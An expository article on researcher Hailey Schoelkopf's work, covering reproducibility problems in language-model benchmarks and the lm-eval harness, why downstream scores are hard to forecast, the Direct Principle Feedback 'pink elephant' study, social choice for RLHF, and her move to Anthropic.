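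The team also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework developed at Stanford, and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. On one benchmark, the new run used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records contained blank answers from Pythia, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low but positive score. On a third, the results agreed about 92% of the time, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the differences.

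Often nobody can work out why scores differ, because the necessary details are missing. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Batzner and colleagues' database keeps conflicting scores side by side, with whatever is known about how each one arose, instead of trying to impose one correct method. This fits the harness's approach and is probably more realistic than expecting every developer to adopt the same test, but it works only if people fill in the details.

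### Why scores are hard to forecast

Schoelkopf also worked on the problem of predicting benchmark scores before a model is trained. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they spend more on training, but scores on particular benchmarks are much less regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer (then at Stanford), Schoelkopf and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores.

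The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The next step considers only the answers on offer:

p_choices(correct) = p(correct) / Σ p(choice_i).

Accuracy is then 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The first quantity depends only on the correct answer, but the other two also depend on the wrong ones.

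Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong answers 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. It gets the question right, and p_choices is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.30, but gives one wrong answer 0.35 and the others 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, yet p_choices has fallen to 0.43 and accuracy has gone from 1 to 0. Someone who perfectly forecast the correct answer's probability could still have failed to predict either drop.

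The team used the harness's default settings to test five families of models, including Pythia, on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the score and the amount of computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share dropped to about 40% when they calculated the score using only the available answer choices, and was lower again for accuracy. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

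The team found that the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, though some researchers had hoped a smoother measure would help. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities and gives partial credit instead of marking each answer right or wrong, but it too depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong answers.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem either. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one, so the changes need not cancel out. A good forecast would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise together as models grew, which gave some hope of doing this, but for any given probability of the correct answer, those of the wrong answers could differ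 by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a convincing case for where the regularity is lost, at least in multiple-choice tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters. They do not provide a working forecast, and they leave open whether anyone could extend the trends for wrong answers to larger models. They also cite work that found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks, so a developer may find it easier to roughly estimate a model's overall ability than to predict its score on a single test.

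### Talks and the turn to agents

Schoelkopf spent much of the summer of 2024 explaining these problems to other researchers and engineers. In June she gave "A Deep Dive on LM Evaluation" at a conference on fine-tuning organized by Maven and Parlance Labs, and spoke about reproducibility to a community group at Cohere For AI. In July she and Sutawika gave a tutorial at ICML, *Challenges in Language Model Evaluations*. In the abstract, they warned that language models can make proper comparison "difficult, misleading, or near-impossible". A careless comparison of the ARC results, for example, would be misleading even though every score in that table is accurate.

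Schoelkopf's interests, as listed on her page, went beyond repeatable scores and included how to test models on complex tasks and "build a science of capability testing". In August she joined a panel at Princeton on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. She discussed the experience of maintaining the harness and what to consider when testing agents.

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues give an example from a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research. Claude Code cost less to run than a rival scaffold, CORE-Agent, with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, much as the switch to letters had helped Mixtral and hurt GPT-NeoX.

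## Alignment papers and the move to Anthropic (2024–2026)

In early 2024, while still maintaining the harness, Schoelkopf co-authored two papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. One tested a simpler way to train a model to follow a rule, and the other discussed whose preferences such training should reflect. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 15 of her preprints up to July 2024, and none of the other 13 is about alignment. By March 2025 she had moved to Anthropic.

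### Direct Principle Feedback

Most companies fine-tune their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, describe it as four steps:

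1. Fine-tune a model on examples of helpful answers.
2. Have a model criticize those answers and revise them, then fine-tune on the revisions.
3. Use the new model to write more answers, and have a person or an AI system rank them.
4. Train the model on the rankings.

Other researchers had shortened the process by leaving out the critiques and revisions. This works for general chat quality, but ranking whatever answers a model happens to write makes it harder to teach a complicated principle. Castricato and colleagues left out the ranking instead. Because a revision should follow the principle better than the original answer, they treated the two as a ranked pair and trained directly on such pairs. Researchers at Hugging Face used the same kind of pair at about the same time, as part of a full reproduction of Constitutional AI.

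The training itself used direct preference optimization (DPO), an existing method that needs no reward model. For a prompt x, a revised answer y⁺ and an original answer y⁻, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the original. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41, but with β at 0.1 it falls only to 0.63. A high β therefore lets a model meet the objective while changing less. The team chose 0.5 because it wanted the model to stay the same in other respects.

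### The pink elephant test

Naming a subject in a prompt can make a language model more likely to mention it, even if the prompt forbids it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities has instructions not to discuss American ones, and a user asks about Stanford. A developer could train a separate model for every forbidden subject, but that would be expensive. The team wanted a single model that would avoid any subject its prompt forbade.

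GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of similar subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, which the team checked by hand. Another model, StableBeluga2, planned and wrote conversations that started on one subject and drifted to the other. It then criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The team had to hide the plan from the model at this stage, because otherwise the forbidden subject tended to remain in the rewritten reply. The finished dataset had 162,000 conversations. The team set aside 2% for testing and kept the test pairs out of training.

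The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject in the test conversations. OpenHermes is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and DPF stands for Direct Principle Feedback.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B with DPF | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B with DPF | 34% | 15% |
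| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no useful effect on the original OpenHermes models. After the training, the same instruction cut mentions by half or more. The larger model came close to GPT-4 but still broke the rule in about one conversation in seven. General ability barely changed. On the harness's version of four standard benchmarks, for example, the larger model's average went from 61.4 to 61.8.

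GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. The harness team warned about the biases of model judges in its paper later that year, but here GPT-4 only had to decide whether the chatbot had mentioned the subject. Two of the authors graded 200 answers without seeing GPT-4's grades. One agreed with GPT-4 on 98.5% of them and the other on 94.5%. They agreed with each other on 95.5%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as a person on this task.

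The baselines are a weaker point, since all of them were existing models with the instruction in their prompts. The team did not run full Constitutional AI, or a version based on ranking, on the same conversations, so the experiment shows that training on revisions works, but not that it works better than the methods it simplifies. The team also left open whether the model could avoid a whole category of subjects or several subjects at once, and acknowledged that the method could make censorship easier.

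According to the contribution statement, Castricato and Nathan Lile came up with the method and the test. Schoelkopf trained the models, helped design and run the evaluation, and was one of four people who wrote the paper.

### Combining conflicting preferences

Direct Principle Feedback lets whoever deploys the model choose the rule. Developers who train a model for everyone have a harder problem, because the people who judge its answers disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that these developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into a decision. The paper came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and appeared at ICML 2024.

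Standard RLHF assumes that a single correct reward function lies behind everyone's judgments, and treats disagreement as noise. In practice the training still combines people's preferences somehow, but nobody has chosen the rule. The paper shows why the rule matters with an example of 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
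| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from the same votes. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

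No rule for combining people's rankings avoids every difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, a rule must follow one person's preferences if it turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how people rank those two. Developers therefore have to decide which properties to give up, and Conitzer and colleagues identify some properties that matter especially for chatbots.

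One is that adding near-copies of an answer should not change the result, since a model often writes several answers that are almost the same. The Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF use implicitly, fails this test badly. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Now add Y′, a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below it. With three answers, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. X gets 104 points from its 52 supporters, but Y gets 52 from them and 96 from the other 48 people, and wins with 148.

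People may also exaggerate. If one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the average is 5. The first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing if the median is used.

The authors' simplest proposal is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt, combine the rankings by an openly chosen rule, and train the reward model on the result. A more ambitious version trains a model ψ to predict how a person with characteristics f would rate answer y to prompt x. The developer then combines the predictions for N people who represent everyone the system affects:

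ρ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)),

where W is the chosen rule, such as the median, and ρ is the reward. A developer could even skip this fine-tuning and hold a simulated vote each time a user asks a question.

These proposals would make the rule explicit, but the paper does not test them, and the second depends on how well people's characteristics predict their judgments. The paper also leaves several questions open, including whether experts' votes should carry more weight and whether groups that disagree strongly would be better off with separate systems, which could then come into conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, describes later work that proves when particular alignment methods violate desirable voting rules, and notes that classical social choice theory misses some distinctive features of the alignment problem.

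Schoelkopf's name on the paper is weak evidence of her views. The paper has twelve authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and several philosophers and voting theorists, and they may not all have favored every proposal. The names are in alphabetical order, so her tenth place does not indicate how much she contributed.

### When she joined Anthropic

Schoelkopf moved from EleutherAI to Anthropic between September 2024 and March 2025. Her résumé of September 2, 2024 gives EleutherAI as her current employer. The earliest dated evidence of the move is from March 2025, when *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al.) listed her at Anthropic, with a footnote saying that she did her work on the paper at EleutherAI.

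The harness's release records fit this. Sutawika and colleagues list her at EleutherAI in the record for version 0.4.5, and she is one of the three people who signed the release notes. The record for version 0.4.8 gives no affiliation for her, and only Baber Abbasi and Lintang Sutawika signed the notes. Princeton researchers who run a public leaderboard for AI agents also thank her as a member of Anthropic, but they give no date. Schoelkopf's personal page still describes her as a research scientist at EleutherAI, but its last news item is from August 2024.

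There is no known announcement of the move, and no known Anthropic paper, system card or post describes her role. An aggregator's copy of her X profile includes the line "hillclimbing towards generality @anthropicai". Hill climbing means making small changes to a solution and keeping those that raise a score, and AI researchers use the term loosely for improving a model's benchmark results step by step. The line could describe work on training or evaluation, or it could be a joke, so it is not enough to identify her team. There is also no evidence that the alignment papers led to the move, although one of them built on an Anthropic method.

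### The harness since late 2024

Abbasi now does much of the harness's maintenance. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists him on the evaluation infrastructure team and no longer includes Schoelkopf. He also prepared version 0.4.12, released on May 11, 2026. In the record for that version, Sutawika, now at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues still list Schoelkopf as second author. None of the changes in that version is hers, so the listing reflects her earlier work.

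Version 0.4.5, the last of these releases she signed, introduced trial support for models that take images as well as text. She, Abbasi and Sutawika added the harness's first image-and-text test, MMMU. Later versions extended the harness to audio, very long documents and programming problems, and added tests in many more languages, including Basque and Moroccan Arabic. Version 0.4.9 also let users choose which questions to run, a first step toward the more efficient multi-prompt testing that researchers had proposed in 2024.

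Models that reason at length before answering have been harder to accommodate, because log-likelihood scoring leaves them no room to reason. Some users turned on a model's reasoning mode for tests scored this way, and the harness failed without warning them. Version 0.4.12 blocks this combination. For written answers, the harness can now remove the reasoning before it scores the answer.

The same release corrected some serious mistakes in individual tests. In GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the harness had been deleting bracketed text from the answers, including parts of mathematical expressions. In RACE, a reading test, it had been leaving out the body of the question. Comparing scores on these tests from before and after the corrections therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

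No reliable count of the harness's users is available. Schoelkopf calls it "widely adopted as the open standard" for one common style of testing in her résumé, but she was one of its maintainers. The number of contributors is better evidence. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, which reproduces the release notes, 43 people made their first contributions in version 0.4.9. Sutawika and colleagues list another 26 for version 0.4.12. Presumably many more people use the harness without contributing to it.
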